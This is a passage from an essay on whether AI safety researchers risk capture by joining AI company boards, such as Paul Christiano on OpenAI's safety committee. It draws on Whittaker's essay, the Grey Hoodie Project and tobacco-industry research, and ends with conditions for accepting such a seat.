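Concern about capture is older than safety researchers' seats on AI company boards. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise protests at Google before she left in 2019, set out an influential version in her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She argued that AI's progress over the previous decade had come mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few companies, and much less from scientific breakthroughs. A professor who wants to study the most capable systems therefore needs those companies' help. The companies can reward friendly researchers with access, jobs and grants. They don't need to threaten anyone, because researchers can see which projects would make a company less willing to help.

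Whittaker compared this with the military's influence over American science during the Cold War, when military money shaped what universities studied and dissenters suffered for speaking out. Her modern example was Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team, who had co-written a paper about the dangers of large language models. On this view, a company welcomes critical research until it threatens the company's business. Whittaker wanted researchers to organise with workers and the communities that AI harms, because she doubted that individual experts could resist the companies.

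In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla tried to measure how common the financial ties were. They searched public information for money or jobs that large technology companies had given to tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Toronto. They found that 58% of the faculty working on AI ethics had received such funding. These were often the people governments would ask for advice about regulating the same companies.

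Their title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry programme to recruit scientists. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused cancer, American tobacco companies promised to support independent research and set up a committee to pay for it. This made them look responsible and helped them present the science as unsettled. The Abdallas argued that technology companies' funding could similarly improve their public image, influence universities' events and decisions, steer researchers' questions, and help the companies find sympathetic academics to promote. They did not claim that computers are as harmful as cigarettes, or that technology executives had a secret plan. They noted that the worst evidence against the tobacco companies came out only after years of lawsuits.

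In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared the research output of five leading AI companies and six universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing models before release, while their attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined.

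Christiano's supporters tend to overlook that board seats can lead to capture by narrowing what counts as safety, even if every researcher is honest. Kolter and Christiano both study how to make models behave as intended. A committee with two such members may examine whether a model could escape its developers' control and pay less attention to whether it takes jobs or gives bad medical advice to millions of people. The committee's remit covers those harms too, but its expertise is narrower.

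### From research grants to board seats

The Abdallas measured how many professors had taken money, but they didn't compare funded researchers with similar unfunded ones, so their figures can't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Research on tobacco comes closer to showing such an effect. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

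That is a huge difference, but it doesn't show how much the companies changed scientists' minds and how much they picked scientists who already agreed with them. The result was equally bad for the public either way, but the distinction matters to someone deciding whether to take a board seat. A researcher whom the company picked because she already agreed with it may never notice any pressure, while one who joined as a critic can watch for signs that her views are drifting.

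A seat can also give a researcher power over the company's products, which a grant does not. The scientists who advised the tobacco industry's research committee helped decide which studies to fund, but they could not take a cigarette off the market. Google's short-lived AI council was fairly similar. OpenAI's committee can require the company to delay a release, so its members can weigh that power against the credibility they lend.

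The comparison is more apt when it comes to dependence. A professor who needs a company's computers and a director who needs its test results both rely on the organisation they are supposed to question. Managers could not cancel Christiano's seat as they might decline to renew a grant, but if he pressed too hard, they could answer his questions slowly and literally. Other directors could also turn against him, as happened in 2023 when a majority of OpenAI's directors removed Greg Brockman from the board in a day.

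Research funding and a board seat may differ most in how many people they affect. Funding reaches thousands of academics and can shape a whole field, whereas a seat directly affects one person. But younger researchers pay attention to what someone like Christiano does. If his appointment makes them more willing to trust OpenAI, or less willing to criticise a company that a mentor oversees, the harm extends well beyond him. The resignation from Constellation suggests that the opposite reaction is also possible, since his appointment drove at least one researcher further from the companies.

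Research on capture therefore gives good reasons to distrust a company's account of why it appointed a critic, and to ask what she depends on. It cannot show that she will stop objecting once she has a vote. Nobody has studied whether this happens to AI safety researchers, and too few of them have served on boards for a comparison like Barnes and Bero's.

### Conditions for accepting a seat

Most proposals for protecting a researcher's independence aim to let outsiders check what the company does with her advice.

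Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain how its safety committee uses its authority. OpenAI has not published reasons for any of the committee's decisions, but it has accepted something similar for Apollo Research, one of its four embedded assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports on its four-month assessment. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI could let the committee publish its reasons on the same terms, since it would be odd for the directors who oversee the whole company to be less free to explain themselves than a temporary assessor.

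Directors who disagree with each other in public have even less protection. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against people who speak publicly after other channels fail. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements for departing staff that year, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that directors have a right to explain a losing vote. A narrow version of that right would let a director say that she had opposed a release and name the type of risk, without giving technical details. Before accepting a seat, a candidate could test the company by telling its leaders where she disagrees with them and that she will keep disagreeing in public, then seeing whether the offer still stands.

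Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the clearest example of a rule against equity, since its trustees can have no financial stake in the company. Christiano says he holds no OpenAI shares, which has the same effect in his case, but OpenAI has not announced a rule that would bind his successors. The Foundation's stake in the business still gives its directors some reason to want a higher valuation, but a much weaker one than personal wealth would.

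Independent staff would probably help the committee more than any rule about money. A participant in the LessWrong discussion asked Christiano whether the nonprofit could employ safety researchers who did not work for the business. The agreement with California would let the nonprofit ask for such staff, but they would also need freedom to investigate. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the terms for OpenAI's outside assessors because the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and only two of the four organisations seem able to interview employees. NPR reported that even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Committee staff with the same restrictions would struggle to find a problem that managers had missed or hidden.

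A researcher doesn't need the company's permission to write down in advance what would make her resign. An Anthropic employee has published some of his grounds for resigning, including a severe or wilful breach of the company's safety policy and the abolition of the Trust without a good replacement. A critic of Anthropic has asked its other employees to do the same. Christiano gave no grounds for resigning in his statement, though one of his defenders on LessWrong trusted him to leave and explain why if the committee proved useless.

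Written grounds for resigning make it harder to get used to things that would once have seemed unacceptable. They also partly solve the problem of confidentiality. A member of OpenAI's committee could announce that she would resign if managers withheld a safety result or if the board cancelled a halt the committee had ordered. Her resignation would then alert the public even if she could not discuss the details. The grounds have to be specific enough for outsiders to interpret, but a company that knows exactly what would make her resign can stop just short of it. To reduce this problem, she could publish a few clear grounds and add that she may also resign for others.
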